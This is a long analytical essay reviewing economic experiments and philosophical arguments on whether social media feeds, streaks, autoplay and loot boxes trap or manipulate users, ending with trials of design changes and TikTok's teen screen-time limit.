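The standard way to value an app is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give it up while others keep using it. By that measure, TikTok is worth an average of $55 a month to each user. But this compares being on TikTok with being left out while others use it. On average, users consider everyone being on TikTok $24 worse than nobody being on it, and being the only one to leave another $55 worse, or $79 in all. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each user is better off staying as long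 as the others do but would prefer that everyone left.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues add in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that students who didn't use the platforms would pay even more on average to have them switched off. When they asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason. The researchers point out that a company can win users by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides video comments from people without an account. An inquiry into features that prolong sessions would overlook this kind of design.

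The result is more solid for TikTok, where 60% of users put a negative value on the platform, than for Instagram, where 46% did. Even for TikTok, only 33% of users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A student might enjoy a month's break with all her friends and still want TikTok to exist. The word "trap" describes that wish for a break less well than it describes a wish that the platform didn't exist. Many students also doubted that the larger study would happen, and in the Instagram survey they put its chances at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so the doubts probably didn't produce the result. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together.

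### How people feel after they leave

In other experiments, researchers pay people to leave a platform and then ask how they feel. In a 2020 study, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists found that four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The bonus in *Digital Addiction* had an effect of the same size, mostly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. Its effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

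*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger study. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least fifteen minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% to stay off it for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, they asked all participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

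Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved this index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically clear, but the Instagram result is less so because its p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.14 once the researchers adjust for the many other outcomes they tested. Both effects are small compared with those of psychological treatments, which improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a meta-analysis that the paper cites. The Facebook effect appeared mainly among people over 35 and the Instagram effect among women under 25, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons.

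People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The study therefore compares Instagram with the apps that replaced it, not with time away from the phone. The participants also left while their friends stayed. If leaving alone is as bad for people as Bursztyn's students implied, missing out may have offset part of the benefit, and a group that left together might gain more. Meta's researchers took part, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

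These results count against the idea that unwanted use makes the average adult miserable. They neither confirm nor refute the economists' account, because a person can lose time she wanted for something else without becoming sadder.

### Whose choice should count

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences are the real ones, so when someone breaks a plan, they treat the plan as what the person really wanted. It isn't obvious why they should. Suppose a woman plans to leave a party at ten but stays until one because she is having her best conversation in months. She hasn't failed at anything, because she knows more at eleven that night than she did when she made the plan at noon.

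The late-night watcher's case is different because her evenings repeat. After thirty of them, she knows what the second hour of videos is like, and she still plans on twenty minutes. She also regrets the second hour the next morning, whereas the party guest is glad she stayed. An advance choice deserves more weight when the person has experience of what she is choosing and agrees with her plan afterwards. Even then, the plan doesn't have to be binding. A limit that makes her wait two minutes before she can extend it still lets her decide, once the temptation has had time to fade.

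People may also call their use excessive because others look down on it. Participants in *Digital Addiction* wanted to cut down on Facebook and games and listen to more music and podcasts, which are also the answers other people would be likely to approve of. Bursztyn and colleagues examined a related possibility, that students simply dislike technology companies or other people's phone use, by repeating their experiment with map apps. Students valued those positively even when everyone would lose them. This rules out a general dislike of phone apps but not disapproval of social media in particular, since few people disapprove of map apps. Giving up money is better evidence than a survey answer, though the sums were modest. A person can also adopt a standard from others and still hold it sincerely, as many people who give up smoking do.

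Requesting a limit is also free, and people may do it to please the researchers. Other economists have found that people sometimes sign up for commitment contracts out of politeness or confusion. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who set tighter limits also tended to report more trouble controlling their use. They add that a separate estimate, based on people's choices about the bonus, implied an even larger problem. This is a good answer to the charge of politeness. However, the limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them. That is more than double the actual fall, mainly because people gave themselves more time. Some were presumably giving in to temptation, while others had set limits that were too strict for the lives they led.

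The samples are also narrow. Bursztyn's students were mostly women, and only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the surveys agreed to take part. Students who refused probably valued the apps more, though 39% of those who refused in the Instagram survey said they would prefer a world without Instagram. In *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) note that most experiments have used people in the United States and Western Europe, and they plan a global one. The shares therefore can't be applied to everyone, but these limits don't undermine the finding that some people are trapped or overuse apps by their own standards.

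Teenagers, whom most of the new laws are meant to protect, raise a deeper problem for this test than sampling does. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled long-run preferences about social media. If so, there is no advance choice to compare with what they do. A 13-year-old who wants no limit may have no self-control problem by this test, but her parents could still reasonably worry.

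### Asking the four users beforehand

The late-night watcher fits the account best, because 100 of her 120 minutes are unwanted by her own standard. That would put her near the top eighth of participants in *Digital Addiction*. She would probably accept a limit if someone offered her one at lunchtime.

The forty-hour player would choose forty hours in advance, so he has no self-control problem, even if he appears to have one. He isn't in a trap either, because he is happy with things as they are. He would be in one if he played mainly to keep up with his team and wished they would all play less.

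The streak keeper has no self-control problem either. If she chose at breakfast whether to open the app that evening, she would choose to open it, because otherwise she would lose her count. But the two questions that the students in Bursztyn's study answered can be applied to her too. She might want $10 to miss a day, which makes the app look valuable, and also be willing to pay $5 to have the counter removed for good. She is trapped by a loss that the app created, without any pressure from other people.

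On payday, the loot-box buyer would probably have refused to spend his rent on loot boxes. A spending cap set that morning would have protected him, but a time limit would not, since he hardly plays. If he had already believed on payday that he was due a win and planned to spend the rent, his spending would have matched his advance choice. The test would not count that spending as unwanted, because it takes people's beliefs about the odds as given.

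## Manipulation, consent and respect for the user's choices

Many critics of feeds and games believe that a company can wrong its users by how it gets them to want more, even if nobody falls ill or loses anything a researcher could measure. Suppose a game kept showing a loot-box buyer how narrowly he had missed the rare item. He may have a complaint about that even if he had planned on payday to spend his rent on the boxes, or if they cost only pennies.

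Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The company builds a feature to prolong use, whether or not the user would endorse the extra use.
2. The feature works by weakening the user's deliberation.
3. The company profits from the extra use.
4. So the company treats the user wrongly.

The last step also requires the assumption that it is wrong to profit by weakening people's judgement for ends they may not share. Few people would reject that assumption in the case of a salesman who keeps refilling a customer's wine glass. People disagree about whether autoplay or a streak weakens judgement in anything like the way wine does.

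### Hidden influence

The second premise depends on what counts as weakening someone's deliberation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting her. Persuaders, who offer reasons, and coercers, who take away options, usually act in the open. By this definition, a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level may be manipulative, but a nutrition label isn't.

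Susser and colleagues think the basic harm of manipulation is to the process of deciding, so a good outcome doesn't remove that harm. If someone secretly steered a man into eating well and exercising, he would be healthier but wouldn't understand his own behaviour. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, for example when it is the only way to save a life.

Electronic Arts' puzzle game fits the definition well because its hidden changes to the boards were meant to keep people playing. A player who continues because she thinks she is improving may be acting partly on a belief the company led her to form.

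Infinite scroll is a much weaker example of hidden influence, because users soon learn that the feed doesn't end. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing a familiar interface, which can hide its influence. But people also stop noticing a comfortable armchair that keeps them sitting, and the armchair isn't manipulating them. A streak is even more open, because it works only if the user sees the number. Some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and that describes streaks better. A critic therefore has to establish the second premise separately for each feature.

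In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock object that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that researchers need to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. Suppose a man invents a story about a colleague's cancer to get his sister to have a lump checked, which she had meant to do for months. He has manipulated her, but she is still autonomous. This is a good objection to sweeping claims about technology and autonomy, but a weaker defense of Electronic Arts, because a player can resent being fooled about why she won without claiming to have lost control of anything.

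### Using people against themselves

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argued in 2021 that companies act wrongly when they addict people to social media. Part of their argument is that addiction damages things a dignified life requires, such as health, friendship and the ability to plan, and that platforms could provide much the same benefits without endless scrolling or unpredictable rewards. This part is only as strong as the evidence of harm, and the large deactivation experiment of 2020 found small average effects. But Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that the companies insult their users, and this objection can apply even when the users aren't addicted.

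Someone who overrides an adult's choice for her own good implies that she doesn't know what is good for her. Bhargava and Velasquez consider it worse to treat her good as irrelevant, as a company does when it studies what keeps her watching and gives her more of it whatever the effect on her. She also supplies the data the company uses to do this, so a feed, unlike a cigarette, can adapt to a particular person and become harder for her to leave the more she uses it.

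Companies can answer that they consider users' interests. Facebook found that sending fewer notifications left people more satisfied, and Meta says it sometimes accepts less time spent in order to improve the experience. These examples count against the first premise if it is meant to describe everything a company does. The premise is easier to defend for particular systems, such as Kuaishou's formula for return visits, which had no term for whether people wanted to be back.

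Indifference to whether a choice is good for someone isn't much of an insult by itself. A customer doesn't feel demeaned when a baker sells him a third bun without asking whether he ought to have it. He might if he learned that she kept notes on when his diets failed and sent buns to his office at those hours.

The third premise is the easiest to establish, but profit alone doesn't make a company's conduct wrong. Bhargava and Velasquez follow the philosopher Allen Wood, who defines exploiting someone as using her vulnerability for one's own ends. That can be innocent, as when a basketball player exploits a defender's lapse of attention, so they add that wrongful exploitation must involve disrespect. Profit matters mainly because it gives the company a motive. A cigarette company profits from a customer who buys a pack a day even if he never smokes, and a streaming service can profit from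 a subscriber who never watches. A company whose feed depends on advertising earns nothing from users while they are away, so it has a stronger reason to keep them looking.

### What makes a pattern dark

A dark pattern is an interface that deceives or manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (2013), Zagal, Björk and Lewis applied the idea to the rules of games. They defined a dark pattern as a pattern that a designer uses intentionally to give players a negative experience, without their consent and against their best interests. They added the consent condition because people choose to play Painstation, even though it punishes them with electric shocks. They added the best-interests condition because of Eternal Darkness, a horror game that displays fake messages about deleted save files. Players don't agree to that trick, but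 it gives them the fright they came for.

One example Zagal and colleagues give is FarmVille, a farming game in which crops withered if the player didn't return in time. The game also rewarded players for recruiting friends, which they compare to a pyramid scheme. One player said his mother joined because a friend asked her to. She could hardly advance without either paying or having eight "neighbours", so she recruited her husband, two of her sisters, her son and his fiancée. Soon they were all planning their days around harvests. Nobody in this story is ill, and some of them may have enjoyed the game, but her son joined with "much dismay" and then recruited others.

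In *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"*, Deterding, Stenros and Montola (2020) call the concept of dark game design patterns incoherent because its definition depends on what designers intend and players accept, yet the 2013 paper labels the features themselves as dark. They also complain that the paper states no ethical framework and offers no data on what players think. They suspect that it turns a preference for older console and PC games into a moral standard for free-to-play games, which were then on the rise.

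The complaint about data is fair, since some players find repetitive tasks restful. The charge of incoherence matters less if designers use the list to decide what to investigate rather than to identify offences. Deterding and colleagues themselves think the paper's questions about transparency and regret are a useful starting point.

Zagal and colleagues hold that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent. They don't count gambling as a dark pattern because gamblers have presumably made an informed decision. But they also cite evidence that people struggle to act against biases they know they have, so a loot-box buyer can know the exact odds and still be unable to stop buying.

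### Playing for points

In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that players can usually adopt goals that would be absurd elsewhere without harm, because they take them on temporarily and keep them apart from the rest of life. A player may care intensely about victory points for one evening and stop caring when the game ends. The points also give her a clear measure of success, which is a relief because ordinary life has no common measure for comparing a day's work with a trip to the aquarium with the children. Twitter's counts of likes, retweets and followers bring the same clarity to conversation, but a user may have come to Twitter for friendship or understanding, and the score can change what she wants from talking to people.

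In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how such a score can take over. A person starts with rich or half-formed values, encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. One of his relatives had planned a long European holiday with two friends, who then turned down the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. A walker can avoid this kind of capture by setting a daily step target, asking after a few months whether her body feels any better, and dropping the target if it doesn't.

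People often consent to value capture, and may buy a step counter precisely because they hope the number will start to matter to them. Nguyen thinks they still lose something, because values designed for everyone fit individuals badly. He compares this to accepting a software licence, where the user agrees to a package without shaping its details. He is undecided about whether capture also violates autonomy, partly because people get so many of their values from others. Value capture is therefore a weaker charge against a company than manipulation. The user can lose something, but Nguyen stresses that Twitter only invites her to give it up.

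Groups too can come to value a metric in place of the goal it stands for. For example, a studio that wants people to have fun but can't measure fun directly may end up caring about return visits for their own sake.

A game's goals can also distract players from other ways of playing and stay on their minds after they stop. In *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, Egerton (2025) argues that makers can gamify games, for example by adding trophies for side tasks such as jumping a skipping rope 1,000 times in Final Fantasy IX. Trophies give players more to strive for, but can draw players away from acting out a character or trying something silly to see what happens. Ranks and battle passes that last for months also give a player reasons to think about the game when she isn't playing. Her freedom in adopting a game's goals matters less if she can't let go of them when she stops playing.

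### The case for leaving people alone

In a discussion published by American Compass, one writer said that he too tries to lure people on to the next page, and that Facebook wants much the same thing. Companies also have no neutral design to choose. When a video ends, the app influences the viewer whether it stops or plays the next one. A critic therefore can't object to a design merely because it influences people.

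Personalisation often serves real tastes, as when a feed shows fishing videos to a retired man who enjoys them. A good bookseller does the same for her regular customers. Mark Zuckerberg has defended targeted advertising similarly, writing that people who have to see ads want relevant ones.

Adults may also spend their time as they like, and they don't have to justify their leisure as self-improvement. Critics once worried about addiction to radio and television as well. Someone who calls a stranger's enjoyment an addiction claims to know the stranger's mind better than he does. The risk is greatest for someone who plays forty hours a week, because people who have decided that he is ill may treat his insistence that he is happy as another symptom.

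Together these points defeat any general case against absorbing design, but they are much weaker against complaints about secrecy or about ignoring what users have asked for. A game can disclose that it adjusts its difficulty, and an app can offer an autoplay switch that stays off once a user turns it off, without overriding anyone's choice. The paternalism objection is strongest against bans that cover adults, because they take features away from people who understand and want them.

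### Would they regret it?

Nir Eyal, a product design consultant, has proposed a test that relies on users' own judgement. He is best known for *Hooked*, a 2014 guide to building habit-forming products, and later wrote *Indistractable*, about controlling one's attention (Fortune, *A tale of two books*, 2020). In an essay that Vator republished, Eyal tells designers who are unsure about a tactic to ask whether people would still do what the designer intends if they knew everything the designer knows, and whether they would regret it. The tactic fails if they would regret it. He explains in Behavioral Scientist that companies could ask a representative sample of users before launch, just as they already test new features.

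Asking users whether they regret an action is cheap and largely avoids the paternalism objection, because users decide what counts as a bad outcome. But the answer depends heavily on which action the company asks about. Someone who watches thirty-second videos for two hours late at night regrets the two hours, even though hardly anyone regrets watching one more video. A company could therefore pass every feature by asking only about a single tap.

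The average for a representative sample can also obscure the people who matter most. If 97 out of 100 loot-box buyers are content and three have spent their rent money, average regret will be very low. The company would need to survey its biggest spenders separately, after their rent was due. Value capture can also keep people from feeling regret. Someone who has come to care about her follower count may not regret the hours she spent raising it. And some regret is nobody's fault, as when a reader stays up until 3 a.m. to finish a thriller and is too tired to work well the next day.

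Eyal also thinks the test is good for business. In InVision's *Nir Eyal wants you to stop blaming technology*, he points out that people don't go back to a grocer who sells them rotten apples. He adds in Big Think's *Use the Regret Test to Promote Ethical Behavioral Design* that people who regret using a product stop using it and warn their friends. That argument works for apples, which are easy to stop buying, but Axbom objects that Eyal's own methods help companies make products harder to stop using. Where those methods succeed, regretful users may stay. In Facebook's 2018 survey, people who reported problem use opened the site more often than similar users did. A company therefore can't rely on the test being profitable, and would sometimes lose money by acting on the results.

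### Two novelists

Suppose a novelist ends every chapter on a cliffhanger so good that people read until three in the morning. She does this on purpose, it sells books, and she never thinks about her readers' sleep. The first and third premises are true of her, yet hardly anyone would say she wrongs her readers. Readers know that thrillers are written to keep them reading, and the book is the same for everyone, so a friend can warn them not to start chapter twelve at bedtime.

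Now suppose she publishes on a screen that secretly measures each reader's pulse. When a reader's pulse slows and he is about to put the book down, the software rewrites the next page so that a stranger knocks at the door. He may enjoy this version more, but he seems to have a complaint that the first novelist's readers don't have.

Secrecy explains more of the complaint than live adaptation does. Live adaptation can't be the whole explanation, because a father telling a bedtime story also watches his daughter's face and adds a dragon when she gets restless. If the novelist had disclosed on the cover that the book would read the reader's pulse to keep him up, and he had bought it for the thrill, much of the complaint would disappear. The rest seems to come from how the novelist uses his pulse. He would have taken his fading interest as a sign that he had had enough, but she uses it as her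 signal to intervene. If the software instead used the same sensor to end the chapter when he grew tired, it would be helping him.

The difference in power between the two novelists matters, even if it is their only difference, as a defender could argue on the grounds that the first would have used the sensor if she had owned one. Readers can cope with ordinary cliffhangers because they get tired or start to see through the trick, and a printed book can't respond when they do.

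Most personalisation is closer to the bookseller than to the pulse reader, because it tracks what people like. But two systems described earlier react to signs that someone may leave. The puzzle game makes its boards easier when a player is likely to quit, and Meta's notification model favours people who would otherwise stay away. The game has more to disclose, because the change to the board is hidden, while people can see notifications and turn them off.

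### What the four users could complain about

A user who watches her feed late at night knows that it doesn't end, so her complaint that infinite scroll manipulates her is weak. Her complaint is stronger if the company ignores a limit she has set, or targets her with a notification because she has been staying away.

The forty-hour player has no complaint about how long he plays, and it would be insulting to tell him that he does. But if he discovered that the game had secretly given him weak opponents after each losing streak to keep him playing, he could reasonably feel cheated of some of his wins, even though the matches did him no harm.

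Nobody has deceived the user who keeps up a Spanish streak. The pressure on her is a small wrong if she never asked for the streak counter, but it is no wrong if she chose the counter to make herself practise. Nguyen allows that the goal of language learning may be simple enough for points to suit it. Her values would be captured if she kept protecting the streak after she had stopped caring about Spanish.

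If the loot-box buyer has read the odds, the sale may not be wrong under an account based on hidden influence. The concept of exploitation better explains what could be wrong with it. A company that saw him buying most heavily after losses, and timed its offers to match, would be using his weakness for its own gain even if it told him it was doing this. If the company sold to everyone on the same terms and had no way of noticing his trouble, the main objection would have to be the harm.

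The paternalism objection is weaker for children, because parents are supposed to make some decisions for them. An eleven-year-old's consent to a game's terms means little, and Zagal and colleagues note that young players may struggle to judge how much time a game will demand. Bhargava and Velasquez add that a child who can't buy cigarettes or enter a casino can easily go online, and faces significant disadvantages by staying off. Parental consent doesn't fully solve the problem, since parents can't see hidden adjustments either.

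Companies may also be able to detect a young person's weak moments. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could work out when young people felt "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements at teenagers. Doing so would be a clear example of the second premise, and a teenager would have little chance of noticing.

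Value capture also works differently in children, who may not yet have settled values for a number to replace. A twelve-year-old still working out what friendship involves may learn from an app that it means exchanging a picture every day. Regret is a poor guide for her too, since she may have no other standard for judging the time she spent.

All of this depends on the user's age. A seventeen-year-old has a much stronger claim than a seven-year-old to make her own choices, even mistaken ones, and she needs some practice making them. A parent might set the younger child's limit, while the older one sets her own and the app keeps to it.

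## Experiments that change or remove design features

An experiment can show that people watch less without a feature such as autoplay, but that doesn't mean the lost minutes were unwanted. People would also watch less if an app kept crashing, even if they wanted to continue. Likewise, an increase in time doesn't show that the extra minutes were unwanted. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users that hiding 82% of the ads raised time on the platform by 6%, probably because the feed had become more pleasant. Experiments on design features therefore need some measurement besides minutes, such as whether people were less satisfied afterwards or wanted the feature back.

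### Bringing back the end of the episode

By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested this setting in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). They recruited 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users in the United States and randomly assigned 38 of them to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They measured viewing from records that participants requested from Netflix, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The researchers adjusted for viewing over the previous six months and found that people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group. Their sessions were nearly 18 minutes shorter, and their pauses between episodes were about 24 seconds longer.

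Viewing rose in both groups, probably because taking part in a study of Netflix made people think about Netflix, but it rose by 21 minutes a day less in the group without autoplay. That is a very large effect, since participants had been watching about 50 minutes a day. With only 38 people in each group, though, a few who started a new series could have shifted the average. The records also count episodes that play while the viewer is asleep, and several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, so part of the difference may be time when nobody was watching.

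A company's own experiments usually find much smaller effects. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that better recommendations raised viewing hours on Netflix by 0.37%, or about eleven seconds a day for someone who watches fifty minutes. Autoplay may well matter more than a modest improvement in recommendations, but a small trial that finds a much larger effect has probably overestimated it.

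Before the study by Schaffner and colleagues, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. One participant didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. Another had started counting episodes because each one now required pressing a button.

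Allcott and colleagues would call a feature addictive if users, choosing in advance, would rather not have it. By that standard, autoplay seems to be addictive for perhaps a third of these viewers and a convenience for half. These shares are rough because participants answered without knowing how much autoplay had added to their viewing, and some wanted it back only because they were used to it. The autoplay study also excluded anyone who had ever turned autoplay off, the people most likely to dislike it.

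Trials of infinite scroll have mostly added reminders to the feed instead of giving it an end. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) followed 72 people for a week and showed them a message, modelled on those of TikTok and Instagram, after fifteen minutes of unbroken scrolling. People at home and in a low mood took longer to stop, and sleepy people resented the message less. *Can't Stop* (2026), a week-long trial with 104 people, compared a similar pop-up with interference that builds up gradually, such as spots that spread across the screen over three and a half minutes. Trials like these can help a designer choose a reminder, but they don't measure how much scrolling a "next page" button would prevent, because the reminder arrives only after fifteen minutes and the feed still has no end.

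Experiments on recommendations have produced less consistent results. *WatchLens* (2026) kept the home feed, the stock of videos and the interface the same, and varied only how a test platform chose what to suggest beside each video. Suggesting similar videos made sessions longer. In *SwitchTube* (2026), though, people used three versions of a YouTube app for a week each and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, spent the most time in the one without recommendations. They started fewer videos in that version than in the one built around recommendations, but watched each one for longer. They normally watched a median of 87 minutes of YouTube a day on their phones, and the test app replaced only a fraction of that, so the result is weak evidence about their total viewing. More time in the app may also not be worse for the user, for example if she finishes one cookery lesson instead of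 sampling six.

### Six seconds before the app opens

Another approach leaves the feed unchanged but makes it slightly harder to open. The phone app one sec makes people wait a moment when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, and gives them the option to cancel. Its lead scientist, David Grüning, and his colleagues followed 280 users for six weeks in a study published in 2023. People cancelled 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together these reduced actual openings by 57%, and people reported being more satisfied with their use.

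The study compared people's use with their own first week. People tend to install such a tool when their use is at its worst, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. A separate online experiment with 500 people gave better evidence about causes. The option to cancel had the largest effect, the delay had a smaller one, and a message asking people to think about what they were doing had no effect.

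The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a version of the same app with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The authority worked with Grüning and the app's developer, who have an interest in a good result. After two weeks of ordinary use, averaging 3 hours and 19 minutes a day, the teenagers spent four weeks with one of three prompts. One group had to say how long they planned to stay each time they opened social media, and got a reminder when the time was up. A second group had to wait six seconds. The third had to say why they were opening social media and how they felt, but only on every fifth opening, and their use barely changed.

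| | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on social media | −31% | −36% |
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Average length of a session | +27% | +40% |
| Overnight gap between last and first use | +16½ minutes | +15 minutes |

Participants reported no change in satisfaction with social media, well-being, feelings of connection to others or fear of missing out. If people can lose an hour a day of something without liking it any less, that hour was probably worth little to them. But they didn't report feeling better either, so whatever replaced the hour may have been worth no more. Kuaishou's system for return visits tries to shorten the overnight gap, so a change that lengthens the gap could help a teenager sleep but look like a failure in a company's retention figures.

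The heaviest users cut down most, by 37% with planning and 42% with waiting. Some of that may be chance, since a teenager whose two baseline weeks were unusually heavy would tend to use less afterwards anyway. Planning also worked better for teenagers who scored high on a social media addiction scale (38%, against 23% for low scorers). The trial had no group without prompts, all the teenagers were volunteers, and the app counted only social media use on their phones, so some use may have moved to a laptop.

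A delay when the app opens adds the same six seconds to a quick glance as to a whole evening of use, which may be why waiting led to fewer but longer sessions. The delay would do little for someone who opens the app once late at night and watches for two hours. Planning would suit her much better, because she would enter twenty minutes as her intended time and get a reminder when it was up.

It is less clear how long such effects last. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) followed 1,039 users of the app for about thirteen weeks on average. Attempts to open restricted apps kept falling, but people regularly took breaks from the tool and overused their apps again until they came back to it. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested settings built into the iPhone, and people began to return to their old use after a few days. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app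 use on well‐being outcomes* reports a three-week randomised trial with 70 iPhone users. It tested a different app, which suggests stopping once people reach a limit they have set. The users spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but their scores for problematic social media use didn't improve significantly. Three weeks may be too short for people to change how they see themselves.

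Notifications can draw people back at any hour, so researchers have tried delivering them in batches. In 2019, Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues reported a two-week randomised experiment with 237 smartphone users in India. People who got notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who got them as usual. People who got none gained little and were more anxious about missing something. If this holds more widely, batching is better than either usual delivery or no notifications, and a company could offer it without removing notifications.

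### Newest posts first

The largest public test of feed ranking took place around the American election of 2020, when academics and Meta randomly gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a feed with the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram over three months. People with chronological feeds spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

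This is strong evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform, but a chronological feed also changes what they see. It can bury a sister's wedding photographs under forty posts from a page the user forgot she followed. Users in the experiment saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes didn't change measurably. A user who closed the app early may have found it easier to stop scrolling, or may have given up looking for the posts she wanted, and time spent doesn't distinguish between the two.

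### Ranking by what users say they want

A company could replace engagement ranking with a chronological feed, or it could rank posts by predicting which ones people would say they wanted to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues explored the second option in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They had about 800 Twitter users answer questions about tweets from their engagement-ranked feeds and tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, which supports the companies' defence of engagement ranking. But they didn't prefer the political tweets it chose, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side.

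When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other side of politics. Nobody used the re-sorted feed day to day, so the study doesn't show whether people would have used Twitter less.

*Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025) measured use in a field experiment with 742 people. They installed a browser extension that, for a random group, hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and the researchers conclude that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". A company that hid toxic text in the same way would apparently lose money, at least in the first six weeks.

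Outside researchers can also re-order a live feed without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for 1,256 users of X over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign, using a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Moving those posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Researchers could use the same method to rank a feed by whether a user is likely to be glad she saw each post, and measure how long she stays.

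### Losing minutes to keep users

Companies have tried some of this themselves. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, summarizes their experience. It is based on a day-long workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, discussed 20 propositions about ranking. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also found that retention rises further when platforms add other signals, such as measures of a post's quality or surveys asking users whether they want more posts like the one shown.

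Those signals can lower use in the short term. Suppose a change to a feed cuts each user's time by 3%, but also cuts the share of users who quit each month from 5% to 4.5%. Ignoring new arrivals, total use relative to the old feed after *n* months is

0.97 × (0.955 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ

Use relative to the unchanged design starts at 0.97 and passes 1 in the sixth month. The company needs about a year to make up the lost use. A two-week A/B test would show a 3% loss and hardly any of the gain, so a manager with quarterly targets would have good reason to drop the change. Facebook's year-long test of notifications followed this pattern, with use falling at first and then overtaking the normal group's.

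Companies sometimes make their feeds worse for users out of impatience. Longer tests would correct this for users who would otherwise quit, but would do little for people who watch late into the night and would stay anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking seldom affect general satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. An unchanged satisfaction score, like the one in the Danish trial, is therefore weak evidence that a change had no effect. They also found that few people use the controls that platforms give them over ranking, which makes improvements harder to detect, although the choices people make with those controls match their survey answers fairly well.

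### The limits that companies offer

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, but teenagers can easily get past the prompt that appears when they reach it. In the company's own test, the prompt cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. The result became public in October 2024, when reporters recovered poorly redacted text from a lawsuit filed by Kentucky's attorney general.

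According to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky's complaint says that TikTok judged the feature by three measures, the first being public trust gained through media coverage. Reducing the time teenagers spent on the app wasn't one of them. The complaint alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, quote a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." They also quote an executive who said that TikTok's videos urging people to take a break were useful as a talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

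TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and that the company had introduced default screen-time limits voluntarily. A plaintiff did select the quotations, but TikTok didn't dispute the test result in its reply. The alleged 10% threshold is more damaging than that result, because it would mean the company had decided in advance how well the limit was allowed to work.

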